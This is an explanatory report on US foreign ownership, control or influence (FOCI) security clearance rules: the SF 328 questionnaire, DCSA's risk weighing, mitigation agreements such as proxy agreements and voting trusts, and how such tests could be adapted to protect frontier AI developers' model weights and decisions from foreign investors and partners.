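# Foreign-influence tests for the investors and partners of frontier AI developers

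## What does the US foreign-influence test ask?

Under US security rules, foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) means a foreign interest's power to direct a company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. The government checks for FOCI before it lets a private company handle classified information, and a company under FOCI gets no access until it has removed or contained that power. The companies that build the most capable AI models have good reason to study this test, because they take money from foreign state funds, sign partnerships in the Gulf, and depend on foreign cloud, chip and lending firms. No FOCI ruling on the investors of such a company is publicly known. Any assessment of those investors therefore has to apply the published rules to the published facts, and it remains an informed interpretation until the government makes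 its own ruling.

### The facility clearance

Companies, like people, can hold security clearances. A company's is called a facility clearance, and it is the government's finding that the company may have access to classified information up to a given level. The rules are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), which is part 117 of title 32 (32 CFR 117) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Without a facility clearance, nobody at the company may see classified material for a contract, even with a personal clearance. A main contractor needs one even if only its subcontractors will handle classified information. A company cannot apply on its own, because a government agency with classified work to award, or a company that already has a clearance, must sponsor it.

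Five bodies can make the finding: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes it for the Defense Department and most other agencies, so "DCSA" below means whichever body decides.

Besides being free of unmanaged foreign influence, the company must be organized under US law, operate from US territory, have a record of lawful dealing, and employ three cleared officials: a senior manager, a security officer, and someone in charge of insider threats. A company can meet most of these other conditions with some hiring and paperwork. The foreign-influence condition is harder to meet because it may require an investor to give up rights it paid for.

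The eCFR text treats new applicants differently from companies that already have a clearance. If DCSA finds that an applicant is under FOCI, the applicant is ineligible until it has put measures in place that satisfy DCSA. These measures range from a board resolution to transferring the foreign owner's votes to approved Americans. A company that already has a clearance may keep it while it negotiates in good faith, as long as nothing suggests that secrets are at risk. If it will not negotiate, DCSA invalidates the clearance. The company then cannot win new classified contracts, and it can continue existing ones only if the government customer agrees. If no measure would remove the danger, DCSA revokes the clearance.

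The test's stated aim is to stop foreign firms from undermining US security in order to get at classified information. It isn't meant to discourage foreign investment in general. The manual's section on FOCI opens with the statement that foreign investment "can play an important role in maintaining the vitality" of US industry, and an older government web page, *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence (FOCI)*, has the same sentence.

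### Two limbs: power and harm

The definition in section 117.11 of the manual has two parts. First, a foreign interest must have the power to "direct or decide issues affecting the entity's management or operations". Second, its use of that power could give someone unauthorized access to classified information or damage the company's performance of a classified contract.

Both parts of the test must be met. A foreign distributor that can dictate the color of a company's packaging has some power over the company, but that power gives it no route to classified information. FOCI rules also don't cover a foreign spy service that wants classified information but has no say in the company, which is a matter for counterintelligence.

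Each limb is broad, however. The harm need only be possible, so DCSA does not have to show a leak or even an attempt. Under the eCFR text, the foreign side need not be using its power, as long as it could do so in future, directly or through others. The power may come from shares, a contract, or "other means", and the rule expressly includes the ability to control or influence the appointment of even one board member. The older government page went further and counted power "whether or not exercised, and whether or not exercisable". The present text leaves out power that is not exercisable, and it is unclear what such a power would be.

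"Foreign interest" is also broad. It covers foreign governments, their agencies and their representatives; businesses formed under foreign law; and anyone who is not a US citizen or national, including permanent residents, however long they have lived in the United States.

FOCI almost certainly covers private foreign investors as well as those backed by a state, although the manual's wording is narrower. In its text as of November 2021, the clause about exercising the power, now or in future, has "the foreign government" as its subject. Read literally, that would exclude a private foreign billionaire. The government-wide rule, the eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, uses "the foreign interest" instead. Two facts support the broader reading: the manual implements the government-wide rule, and it lists state ownership as only one of eight factors, which would be strange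 if every case had to involve a state. Under either wording, a case is easier to bring when a state backs the investor.

The definition is not a relic. A rule that the Defense Department proposed in May 2026, which would take the test beyond classified work, adopts the 117.11 definition by reference, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). ("DoW" is the Department of War, the Defense Department's newer name.)

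### The questionnaire

DCSA starts from what the company itself reports on Standard Form 328 (SF 328). The government's forms library, at GSA's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), lists a revision of February 2026. The questions and numbers below are those of the May 2025 edition, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). It has nine questions. Each takes a yes or a no, and each yes needs documents behind it. (The official estimate is that the whole exercise takes 100 minutes on average, which seems optimistic for a company with several hundred shareholders.)

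| Question | What the company reports | Threshold for "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign holdings in the company | 5% of any class of shares or units, or of total committed capital |
| 2 | The company's own holdings in foreign entities | 10% of the foreign entity |
| 3 | Foreign directors and managers | None: one person is enough |
| 4 | Foreign power over appointments or decisions | None: unused power counts |
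| 5 | Contracts, grants, side letters and other arrangements with foreign persons | None |
| 6 | Debts and other obligations to foreign persons | None |
| 7 | Income from foreign persons in the last fiscal year | 5% from a single source, or 15% in total |
| 8 | Managers who also work for or advise foreign persons | None |
| 9 | Anything else that could give a foreign person control or influence | None |

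The form uses the term "foreign person", which includes any entity that a foreign person controls or could control. A New York subsidiary of a foreign bank therefore counts as a foreign person, even though it is registered as a US company.

The 5% threshold in Question 1 applies separately to each class of shares and covers both direct and indirect holdings. A company that answers yes must also add together the smaller holdings of investors who are affiliated or from the same country, and name each investor if the total is 5% or more. For example, it must name two funds from the same country that hold 3% each, although it would not have to name either fund if it were the only one. The company must also list every holder's voting rights alongside its equity, disclose conversion rights, and provide a diagram of the ownership chain above the company.

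Nominee holdings are shares registered in the name of a broker or other stand-in instead of the real owner. They had their own question until the 2025 revision moved them into Question 1, as Mondaq's *DCSA Releases Updated Standard Form 328 Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* explains. Once nominees hold 5% of a class of voting stock, the company must now identify each foreign institution with 5% or more of the votes. It must also report whether any investor has ever tried to influence appointments or strategy, even if the attempt failed.

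Question 2 covers what the company itself owns abroad. If the company relies on one of those foreign affiliates for research, software development or similar services, it must also answer yes to Question 5.

Questions 3, 4 and 8 concern people. For Question 3, the company lists every non-American director or manager, with their immigration status and any earlier professional, academic or family ties to the owners or other managers. Question 8 covers American executives who sit on a foreign board or consult for a foreign firm. Each of them fills in a separate statement, including the share of working time and the number of visits a year. Question 4 is closest to the legal definition. A company must answer yes if any foreign person could control who joins or leaves the board or management, or could control any decision of the company, through shares, a contract or any other means. Under the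 instructions in the Department of Defense form, the company can't answer no on the grounds that the investor has never used the right. It also has to explain whether the foreign person can decide alone or needs the consent of others.

Almost any company with business abroad will have to answer yes to Question 5, which covers banks, suppliers, resellers, visa sponsorships and technology-sharing agreements. A company with a great many foreign dealings may summarize them by country if they are unrelated to defense or nuclear matters and worth under 5% of gross income. It must still identify every foreign source of products or services that it uses on government contracts, and every foreign provider of services that substantially aid its operations, such as information technology, recruiting or finance.

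Question 6 covers debt. The company reports what collateral it has pledged, what happens if it defaults, how much of the company a lender would own after converting debt into shares, and whether any covenant would let outsiders take over operations. It also reports its total assets and liabilities for three years, presumably so that DCSA can judge how likely a default is.

The only threshold that changed is in Question 7, where the threshold for total foreign income fell from 30% to 15%. Holland & Knight's *Are We All Clear?* (2025), a podcast on clearances, calls this one of the most significant changes in the new form. The 5% threshold for a single foreign source applies to revenue or to net income, so a foreign customer that accounts for a small share of sales could exceed it in a year of low profits.

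A company can lose its clearance for giving a false or partial answer, and knowingly giving one is a federal crime. After the first filing, the company must update the form whenever its circumstances change materially. A cleared company must also notify DCSA when it begins talks on a merger with, or takeover by, a foreign interest.

### How DCSA weighs the answers

A yes on the form is not a finding of FOCI. Under the eCFR text it sets off a "risk-based determination" of whether the company is under FOCI at all, how much risk that brings, and what action, if any, would make the risk acceptable. A page of noes is no guarantee of safety either, because DCSA can act on information from elsewhere. These are the factors it must consider:

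- any record of economic or government espionage against US targets
- enforcement actions over the unauthorized transfer of technology
- the record of compliance with US laws, regulations and contracts
- the type and sensitivity of the information the company would see
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign influence, including whether the stake is a majority or a minority and who stands at each level up to the ultimate parent
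- security and information-exchange agreements with the country concerned
- ownership or control, in whole or in part, by a foreign government
- anything else that shows a foreign interest's ability to control or influence the company

An American start-up is unlikely to have an espionage record, but the manual's factors also apply to the foreign interest and that interest's home government. DCSA's own list, as reproduced by LA APEX, a Louisiana advice service for government contractors, applies to the same three parties. The review therefore considers the home government's record even when the investor's own conduct is spotless. The two lists differ slightly on technology transfer. The manual's factor covers enforcement actions against the company, while DCSA's version also covers "engagement" in unauthorized transfer and does not limit it to the company, so it could include a foreign government's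 past conduct.

DCSA must consider all of this "in the aggregate". The rule contains no scores, weights, or pass/fail percentage. The 5%, 10% and 15% thresholds on the form determine only what a company must report. Other regulators do use a fixed threshold. In the arms-export rules, the eCFR's *Foreign ownership and foreign control* defines foreign ownership as foreign persons owning more than 50% of a firm's voting securities. A share register is enough to calculate this, but not to determine FOCI. According to the law firm White & Case's *FOCI Update*, DCSA no longer looks primarily at ownership. Instead, it assesses control and influence case by case and expects companies to disclose rights as minor as a board observer seat.

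The advantage of this approach is that an investor cannot defeat the test by stopping at 4.9%. The disadvantage is that a company cannot work out its own result in advance, and two companies with identical share registers may get different results because one wants access to more sensitive secrets. A change in the foreign intelligence threat can also justify new security terms later, even if the company and its investors have done nothing new. The government has channels for appeal, but a judgment about risk is much harder to overturn than an arithmetic error.

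### A worked example

A hypothetical company with 100 million shares, all of one class, wants a facility clearance. A Norwegian pension fund owns 6 million shares (6%). It votes at annual meetings like any other shareholder and has no other rights. A second fund owns 3 million shares (3%), and its shareholder agreement lets it name one of the company's nine directors. This fund is owned by the government of another country, which has a record of economic espionage and no security agreement with the United States.

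Only the Norwegian fund counts under Question 1, because its 6% stake is over the threshold and the state fund's 3% stake is under it. But the state fund is the greater concern, because it has the right to name a director. That right is power over an appointment, so the company must answer yes to Question 4 even if the fund has left the seat empty. Under Question 5, the company must also report the agreement that grants the right. If the fund picks someone who is not an American, the company must answer yes to Question 3 as well.

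The next step is to apply the definition. With 6% of the votes and no special rights, the Norwegian fund can direct or decide very little. If the Norwegian state owns the fund, the government-ownership factor applies, but Norway is a NATO ally and DCSA would find little cause for concern in the other factors. DCSA will probably take no action, or at most require a board resolution certifying that the fund is excluded from classified information.

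DCSA would probably find FOCI in the state fund's 3% stake and require real safeguards. The company could argue that one director out of nine cannot decide anything alone, so the fund lacks the power to "direct or decide". That is a fair point on a strict reading of the first limb. But the rule lists influence over "one or more" board seats as a way of exercising the power, and the eCFR text provides a separate remedy for an investor who does not control the company but has a right to a board seat. That remedy would have no purpose if a single seat could never matter. A director can also read board papers, question managers, and learn which contracts the company is pursuing, which is enough to make the harm limb plausible. The espionage record, the state owner and the missing agreement make a FOCI finding more likely.

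Small differences in the facts can change the answer. If the state fund gave up its right to name a director, most of the case against it would disappear. If its 3 million shares belonged to a special class of 20 million, it would own 15% of that class, and Question 1 would also apply to it.

### FOCI and CFIUS

People often confuse FOCI review with the work of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), partly because the rules use similar wording. "Control" in the CFIUS regulations, at the eCFR's *Control*, also means power "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised". A FOCI review begins because a company needs access to classified information, and it covers the company's whole situation, including loans, customers and contracts that involve no purchase of shares. CFIUS reviews a transaction, whether or not the business does any classified work. According to the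 Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), that means deals that could give a foreigner control of a US business, some real-estate deals, and some smaller investments in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The smaller investments count if they give the foreign investor certain "access, rights, or involvement", in the words of CFIUS's *Laws and Guidance*. DCSA or another security agency decides a FOCI case. The Treasury chairs CFIUS, whose other members include the heads of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and two White House offices. DCSA can demand safeguards and can refuse or withdraw a clearance, but it cannot forbid anyone to buy shares, and a company that does not want classified work can ignore the FOCI process. CFIUS can attach conditions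 to a deal, and on its recommendation the President can suspend or prohibit one. When a deal involves a company with classified work, the two reviews run in parallel on separate timelines. If the parties cannot agree with DCSA on the main terms of a FOCI plan, DCSA may recommend that CFIUS open a full investigation. Even if CFIUS approves the deal, the company may still lose its clearance because of the investor.

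## What must a company do once foreign influence is found?

After a finding of FOCI, DCSA notifies the company, which has 30 calendar days to propose a plan for limiting the foreign interest's power. DCSA then has 30 days to respond, and it may accept the plan, reject it or negotiate for a stronger one. These deadlines come from the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a manual for the officials who handle such cases. A company that disputes the finding or the remedy can appeal to DCSA's director within 30 days.

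Most plans center on one of six mitigation instruments. The table below ranks them in the same order as *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023), a slide presentation by the head of DCSA's vetting division. The foreign investor gets no classified information under any of them, but they differ in how much say it keeps over the rest of the business.

| Instrument | Usual trigger | Board | What the foreign investor keeps and loses | Classified categories closed to the company |
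|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority stake, no power to name a director | Unchanged | Keeps its shares and votes; loses any chance of a post that could affect classified work | None |
| Special board resolution | Minority stake, foreign debt or foreign suppliers that call for more than a plain resolution | Unchanged | As above, with lenders and suppliers under the same bar | None |
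| Security control agreement | Minority stake with a right to board representation | At least one outside director joins | Keeps its seat and its votes; its director stays away from classified work | None |
| Special security agreement | Ownership or effective control | Outside directors outnumber the investor's directors | Keeps a voice in the business; loses its board majority | Top Secret and four other categories, unless the government makes an exception |
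| Proxy agreement | Ownership or effective control | Three proxy holders and cleared executives | Keeps the profits and a veto over a few major transactions; loses its votes and seats | None |
| Voting trust | Ownership or effective control | Three trustees and cleared executives | As under a proxy agreement, but also loses legal title to the shares | None |

### Resolutions

A board resolution is a formal statement in which the company's directors identify the foreign shareholders and the size of their holdings. The directors certify that these shareholders do not need classified information and will not get it, and that the company will keep them out of positions from which they could affect classified contracts. The board renews the certification every year. The example in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a web page with sample texts, is a British national who owns 10% of the voting stock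 and cannot appoint a director. Such an investor gives up very little, because nobody had promised them classified information.

The regulations list special board resolutions among the remedies for influence unrelated to ownership, but do not specify what one must contain. The most detailed public account is *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, by ISI, a firm that sells compliance services to contractors. The company does not need outside directors, but it must attach four schedules to the resolution, listing its foreign shareholders, its foreign creditors, the companies it controls, and the foreign suppliers it uses on classified contracts. The resolution bars the listed shareholders, creditors and suppliers, along with their employees and agents, from classified work. The company must also write a quality management plan (QMP) explaining how it checks that foreign software and parts do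 not endanger classified contracts. Each year it certifies to DCSA that the schedules are still correct.

According to ISI, the special resolution is the most common instrument, and DCSA is enforcing it more strictly than before. ISI has a service to sell, which is a reason to treat its warning about enforcement with some caution. The schedules are more informative, because they apply much the same exclusions to a foreign lender or supplier as to a foreign shareholder. Kitzman's slide is confusing because it lists the special resolution under "no control" but then describes the foreign interest as having "minority ownership and control". The same entry describes the risks as operational and "related to influence", which fits ISI's account of an investor or partner without control.

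### The right to name a director

A resolution is enough only if the foreign interest lacks the votes to elect a director and has no other right to board representation. If it can put someone on the board, DCSA usually chooses a security control agreement. DCSA's example is a Danish corporation with 25% of the votes and a right to appoint directors.

Whether a shareholder can elect a director depends on the company's voting rules as well as the size of the stake. If each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, a 15% shareholder cannot elect anyone whom the other shareholders oppose. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. Under that system, anyone with more than a tenth of the votes can secure one seat on a nine-member board.

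Under a security control agreement, the investor appoints an "inside director", who votes on ordinary business but has no clearance. The Department of Defense manual requires the company to add at least one outside director and lets DCSA ask for more if the risk justifies it. In Holland & Knight's podcast episode *FOCI Mitigation* (2024), however, the lawyer Antonia Tzinova says that outside directors always outnumber inside ones. The manual sets that rule only for the stricter special security agreement, so she may be describing what DCSA usually asks for.

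### Ownership or effective control

The heavier instruments apply once a foreign interest "effectively owns or controls" the company. A majority of the votes clearly qualifies, but the regulations give no percentage below that. A 30% holder might have effective control if thousands of small shareholders own the rest, and none if an American founder holds 60%. Contract rights also count. Brower and Capito (2025), both lawyers at Morrison Foerster, point out in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that a minority investor with a veto over board decisions may need more than the usual minority instruments. Under the Department of Defense manual, the triggers are not binding criteria, so a company cannot insist on a lighter instrument because its investor meets the trigger for it.

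A special security agreement lets the foreign owner keep a minority of the board seats. DCSA's standard board has three outside directors, one or two cleared executives, and one or two inside directors who represent the owner. The owner can still block a merger, the sale of substantially all the assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy if it had the right to do so before the agreement.

A proxy agreement removes the foreign owner from the board. Three approved US citizens join the board, vote the owner's shares, and run the company without taking instructions from the owner. They need the owner's consent only for fundamental steps such as selling the business, pledging its stock, merging, dissolving it or filing for bankruptcy. The company must also have the organization and finances to operate on its own, which could be difficult for a subsidiary that depends on its parent's money. A voting trust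 is almost the same, except that the trustees take legal title to the shares. Proxy agreements, voting trusts and special security agreements all expire after five years.

A special security agreement and a proxy agreement have the same trigger, so the choice between them depends mainly on how sensitive the work is and whether the owner is a foreign state.

### National interest determinations

The government uses the term "proscribed information" for its most sensitive categories: Top Secret information, intelligence that needs special handling, special access programs, communications-security material such as encryption keys, and nuclear weapons data. A company under a special security agreement normally cannot see any of this until DCSA makes a national interest determination, a finding that access would be consistent with US national security. The other instruments don't require this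 determination.

Under the current eCFR text, DCSA makes the determination, although the 2014 manual assigned it to the agency awarding the contract. For three of the categories, DCSA also needs the agreement of the agency in charge: the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence, the Energy Department for nuclear data, and the National Security Agency for communications security. Each has 30 days to agree, refuse or ask for more information. A refusal applies only to that agency's category. An approval can cover a single contract or a whole program, and it remains valid after a renewal on the same terms.

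Since October 1, 2020, companies in the "national technology and industrial base" that operate under a special security agreement have not needed a national interest determination. Wifcon's *Removal of National Interest Determination Requirements for Certain Entities* includes the provision that exempts them, Section 842 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The base covers the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. The exemption covers a US subsidiary whose parent companies are all in those countries, so a British-owned contractor can qualify but a German-owned or Emirati-owned one cannot. Other companies may also be exempt for particular categories under DCSA's guidance.

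The Defense Department also cannot award a contract involving proscribed information to a company that a foreign government effectively owns or controls, unless the Secretary of Defense or a delegate grants a waiver. According to the Department of Defense manual, a proxy agreement or voting trust makes the waiver unnecessary because it cancels the foreign government's control. A sovereign wealth fund with a controlling stake would therefore have a strong reason to accept either arrangement. The ban would not apply to a company in which the fund held only a small stake and had no control.

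### The people and plans behind an agreement

Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must live in the United States, hold a security clearance at the company's level, and have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. Tzinova describes the typical candidate as a retired general or former senior official with some managerial experience. In 2024 she said about 170 to 176 companies were under such arrangements, so the pool of experienced people is small.

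The foreign owner nominates these directors, and DCSA vets them. The owner negotiates their pay before they start, so it cannot use a raise to influence them later. It can remove them only for cause and, except in an emergency, only with DCSA's approval. According to Holland & Knight, even an American buyer who replaces the foreign owner needs DCSA's approval before dismantling the arrangement, and getting it can take close to a year.

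Lawyers and officials describe these directors' loyalties a little differently. Brower and Capito say the directors put national security first, and the company and its shareholders second. DCSA's archived page *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities* describes them as acting in the company's best interests, consistent with national security. The order could matter if, for example, the owner wanted to close a loss-making production line that a military program needed. Brower and Capito also warn that if an owner tries to remove a poor director, the director may complain to the government about improper foreign control.

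Under a security control agreement or any stricter arrangement, the board must have a permanent government security committee. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any cleared executives on the board. The committee oversees classified work, and its chair must agree before management can replace the company's security officer. DCSA meets with the committee at least once a year. The chair files an annual report that must describe every breach of the agreement, including accidental ones.

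Written plans then turn the agreement into daily rules. A technology control plan limits what employees and visitors who are not US citizens can see, with measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas. An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from the owner's. It must include a diagram of every shared and protected network, and it covers firewalls, email servers, remote administration, and telephone and video calls. A facilities location plan covers offices near the owner's, since the company generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent.

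A separate document, the affiliated operations plan, covers anything the company and the owner's group do for each other, from payroll to joint commercial projects. Brower and Capito report that the government's template bans most of these dealings or requires advance approval. They advise companies to negotiate exceptions at the start, even though that takes longer. An investor that bought its stake to collaborate with the company may care more about this plan than about its board seats.

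Visits by the owner's staff also need supervision. Under a special security agreement, the government security committee decides how much notice they must give before a routine business visit. A proxy agreement has no category of routine visits. DCSA treats an agreement as final only after it has approved the plans it asked for.

### Influence without shares

A lender, customer or supplier can have power over a company without owning any of it. Section 2004.34 of title 32, the government-wide rule in the eCFR, therefore separately lists remedies for foreign control or influence that does not come from ownership.

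Several remedies reduce the foreign party's power directly. If a foreign bank's loan agreement lets it approve the annual budget, the company can renegotiate that clause or repay the loan with money from an American bank. If one foreign customer supplies a third of the company's revenue, the company can find other customers or show that it would survive losing this one. It can also end a contract or pay off a debt that it is struggling to service.

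Other remedies leave the relationship in place and protect the classified work from it. The board can give independent directors specific oversight duties, or the company can set up a committee of senior executives to review anything that affects classified contracts. The company can also move the classified work into a separate building or unit, or adopt a special board resolution. The Department of Defense manual also lists appointing a technology control officer.

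The rule doesn't match particular remedies to particular kinds of influence. Brower and Capito write that in recent years DCSA has begun to mitigate foreign influence from commercial relationships, using terms it designs for each case. That flexibility suits AI developers' varied dealings with cloud, chip and lending partners, but it makes the outcome harder to predict for a commercial partner than for a shareholder.

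Under the Department of Defense manual, the ability to influence even one board appointment "by any means" raises an ownership concern. A foreign lender with a contractual right to name a director could therefore face the same remedy as a shareholder with a board seat, even if the lender held no stock.

### One company, three stakes

A hypothetical US software company does classified work at the Secret level. It has one class of shares and seven directors, two of whom are cleared executives. A privately owned German manufacturer buys 4% of the shares and gets no special rights. The stake is below the reporting threshold for a single holder, and DCSA would probably require nothing. If DCSA wanted reassurance, a board resolution would be enough, and the same seven directors would stay in either case.

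The manufacturer then raises its stake to 15% and gains the right to name one director. An American founder still controls the company, so a security control agreement fits. The board grows from seven to nine members by adding one German appointee and one outside director. The German appointee can vote on budgets and products. The outside director and the two cleared executives form the government security committee, and the company writes a technology control plan before German engineers visit.

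With 60% of the shares, the manufacturer owns the company, so DCSA would turn to a special security agreement. The German manufacturer might then appoint only two of the new board's seven directors, alongside three outside directors and two cleared executives. The company cannot use its old independent directors as outside directors because they have previously been involved with it.

Secret-level work can continue on those terms. If the company wants a Top Secret contract, it needs a national interest determination, since Germany is outside the exempt group. If DCSA refuses, the manufacturer can offer a proxy agreement. Its two appointees would leave the board, which would then consist of three proxy holders and two cleared executives. The three outside directors could become the proxy holders, because the rules don't count service as an outside director as previous involvement. The manufacturer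 would still receive its share of the profits, but it would know little about the business beyond what the proxy holders chose to report.

The defense contractor Leonardo DRS, whose majority shareholder is Italian-owned, works under this kind of arrangement. Its amended proxy agreement took effect on March 1, 2025, according to a company securities filing.

A company can try to limit how much of its business an agreement covers by moving its classified work into a subsidiary. In August 2026, the cybersecurity company Claroty set up a separate subsidiary for all its federal, state and local government work while it pursued FOCI mitigation (Smith, 2026, *Claroty Forms Public Sector Subsidiary*). Brower and Capito recommend considering this approach but caution that it may work only if the subsidiary can largely support itself.

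### When mitigation fails

If no plan satisfies DCSA, an applicant gets no clearance, and a company that already has one faces invalidation or revocation. If a foreign buyer completes a purchase before an acceptable agreement is in place, DCSA invalidates the company's clearance until the company has submitted an acceptable plan and agreed to interim safeguards. DCSA may also refuse a clearance if it cannot identify who is behind a foreign stake of 5% or more, such as the investors in a hedge fund.

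If a company can't or won't accept mitigation, DCSA can in exceptional cases grant it limited eligibility for a single, narrowly defined contract, provided the contracting agency confirms that the access is essential. The investor's home country must normally have an industrial security agreement with the United States, though a compelling need can override that condition. The eCFR text rules out limited eligibility for proscribed information when a foreign government owns or controls the company.

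The FOCI rules do not themselves order anyone to sell shares. DCSA can impose "any security method, safeguard, or restriction" it thinks necessary to protect classified information, and it could in principle reject every plan that left a particular investor in place. The company could then hold a clearance only if that investor sold its shares, but it could choose to give up classified work instead. A company that earns nearly all its money from commercial customers might prefer to do so. A compulsory sale would need another legal basis, such as a presidential order after a CFIUS review.

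## What would the test protect at an AI developer, and where does it already apply?

The FOCI rules protect classified information, and a frontier AI developer, or lab, holds very little of it. Its most valuable secrets are commercial. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, matter most because anyone who copies them can run the model. A cleared lab could in principle keep a foreign investor away from every classified document and still let it study the weights of a commercial model, unless export controls or a clause in the lab's agreement with DCSA prevented that. Applying the test to the lab as a whole would require rewriting the definition.

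### The definition rewritten for a lab

A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has power over it that could harm classified information or classified work. For a lab, the power would be the ability to direct or decide when the lab releases a model, who gets access to it, where it runs, or what it refuses to do. The harm would be damage to work that depends on the lab's models, or unauthorized access to its model weights, unreleased models, training methods, security designs or customer data. This adaptation of the existing test to a lab's main assets and decisions has no legal force.

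"Unauthorized" is the hardest word to apply to an AI lab. The government decides who may see classified information, whichever company stores it, but a lab owns its model weights and can share them with anyone the law allows. If its board votes to send a copy to a partner's data center abroad, the partner's access is authorized, even if the decision was unwise. The rewritten test would work only if someone outside the lab had a say in who may receive what, through a government list or a binding promise that the lab could not change alone.

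Classified documents also carry markings, so a contractor knows which ones it must protect. A lab would need to mark its own sensitive information. The file containing the weights is an easy case, but a chart of an unfinished model's test scores is harder because investors have good commercial reasons to ask for it.

### Routes to the assets

An investor or partner could reach these assets in several ways. An investor might use a data room, which is an online folder of confidential documents that a company opens to prospective investors or lenders. A partner might use a seconded engineer, who works at the lab while remaining the partner's employee.

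| Asset | What a foreign party could gain | Likely routes |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy that the lab cannot recall | Hosting; a seconded engineer with access to storage systems |
| Unreleased models | Early warning of new abilities, or early use of a model with unfinished safeguards | An early-access deal; a demonstration on a site visit; test results in a board paper |
| Training methods | A cheaper way to build a similar model | A seconded engineer; joint research; technical answers in a data room |
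| Security designs | A guide to stealing everything else | A data room; a security review before a hosting deal |
| Customer data | Prompts and files from companies and governments | Hosting; technical support by the partner's staff |

Hosting is the most direct route to the weights, because a data center's machines must load them to run the model. Encryption makes copying harder, but the data center's operator still controls the building and usually employs the people inside it. A board seat is a poor route to the weights, since directors receive summaries. But a summary could still tell a foreign intelligence service something useful, such as that an unreleased model is unusually good at finding software flaws. What a seconded engineer learns is the hardest to contain afterward, because the developer can't take it back.

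Some customer data is out of an investor's reach because the lab doesn't have it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains rare public evidence on this point. In that case, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sued the Defense Department. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down a model on the department's systems. A foreign shareholder in Anthropic therefore could not get military prompts through the company. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the commercial service, where the company's safeguards can monitor use in real time.

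### Power over decisions

A foreign government might care more about how a lab uses its model than about copying it. A state-backed investor with a veto over the lab's next funding round could ask the lab to delay a model that is good at breaking into that state's telephone networks, or to give the state's ministries access before anyone else. It could press for a model that avoids criticizing the state's rulers, or for terms of use that forbid certain military work. It could also offer cheap loans and electricity on condition that the lab run its models in the investor's country. That would put the model weights on machines within the government's reach, so influence over the lab's decision would also give the government access to the weights.

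A company can exert this kind of bargaining pressure without holding shares or board seats. A lab that needs a very large data center within a year may find it hard to refuse the only company willing to build one. The FOCI definition is broad enough to cover such pressure, but unwritten pressure is hard to detect from a form.

The California case also helps show when influence over a model would matter. A deployed Claude model does not change unless Anthropic trains a new one to replace it, and cloud providers and the Defense Department test each new model before use. The limits on military use are contractual, and the California court found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them. A foreign interest seeking to affect the military's copy would therefore have to act before delivery, through the training or the contract. The government's lawyers eventually took a similar view.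 They first warned that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during an operation, but later argued only that it might deliver a "poisoned" update.

Access and influence can exist separately, and they need different remedies. A passive fund with a right to technical briefings has access without influence, while a lender that can block a new data center has influence even if it never sees a technical document. A lab can limit access by withholding documents, separating its networks, escorting visitors, or keeping the weights on machines that the foreign party does not operate. To limit influence, it has to remove the veto, add outside directors, or give the votes to approved Americans through a proxy agreement. A proxy agreement would do little to limit the access of a shareholder that also hosted the weights, because the shareholder's engineers would still run the machines.

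The existing definition of FOCI requires power over the company, so it largely excludes a party that has access but no power. DCSA could argue that a host able to switch off the service has power over the lab's operations. That argument is weaker if the lab uses five hosts and could drop any of them, although each host would still have a copy of the weights. A test designed for labs would need to cover access directly.

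### Where FOCI rules already bind

The rules apply in full when a lab or its subsidiary seeks a facility clearance. According to the California court, DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. DCSA must therefore have accepted Anthropic's investors at the time, with or without conditions. This is the closest thing to a public judgment on a frontier lab's shareholders, but it is limited evidence. The court's one-sentence account gives no date or mitigation terms, and a clearance does not settle whether later investors are acceptable.

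If a lab puts its government work in a subsidiary, DCSA must protect the subsidiary's classified contracts. The parent would probably still train the models and store the weights, so even an arrangement that fully insulated the subsidiary could leave the parent's investors with whatever access to the weights they had before.

Congress extended the test to unclassified defense work in section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020. DoD's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2024), Instruction 5205.87, puts the section into effect. It covers contracts, subcontracts and research awards worth more than $5 million. Contractors for commercial products and services are exempt, but a designated official can override the exemption if the contract could endanger national security or "sensitive data, systems, or processes".

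The instruction defines FOCI separately for companies without a clearance, and that definition is probably the closest existing text to the rewritten one above. It covers influence that could compromise sensitive data, systems or processes, such as personal information and national security systems, or that could hurt the company's performance of the contract. If the military used a lab's model to plan operations, an official could plausibly decide that theft of the weights would compromise a national security system. The argument would be much weaker for a model that drafts memos.

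The review happens before the department chooses a contractor. DCSA has 25 working days to deliver its assessment and a plan for reducing any risk, and it can reuse a review from the past 12 months if ownership has not changed. DCSA makes a recommendation, and an official in the part of the department awarding the contract decides. If nothing can reduce the risk enough, the department cannot award, amend or extend the contract. Otherwise the two sides agree on measures before the award and put them in place within 90 days after it. (DoD specifies calendar days in one paragraph and working days in another, a difference of about five weeks.) DCSA ends the measures when the contracts end, even though the lab still has the same weights and investors.

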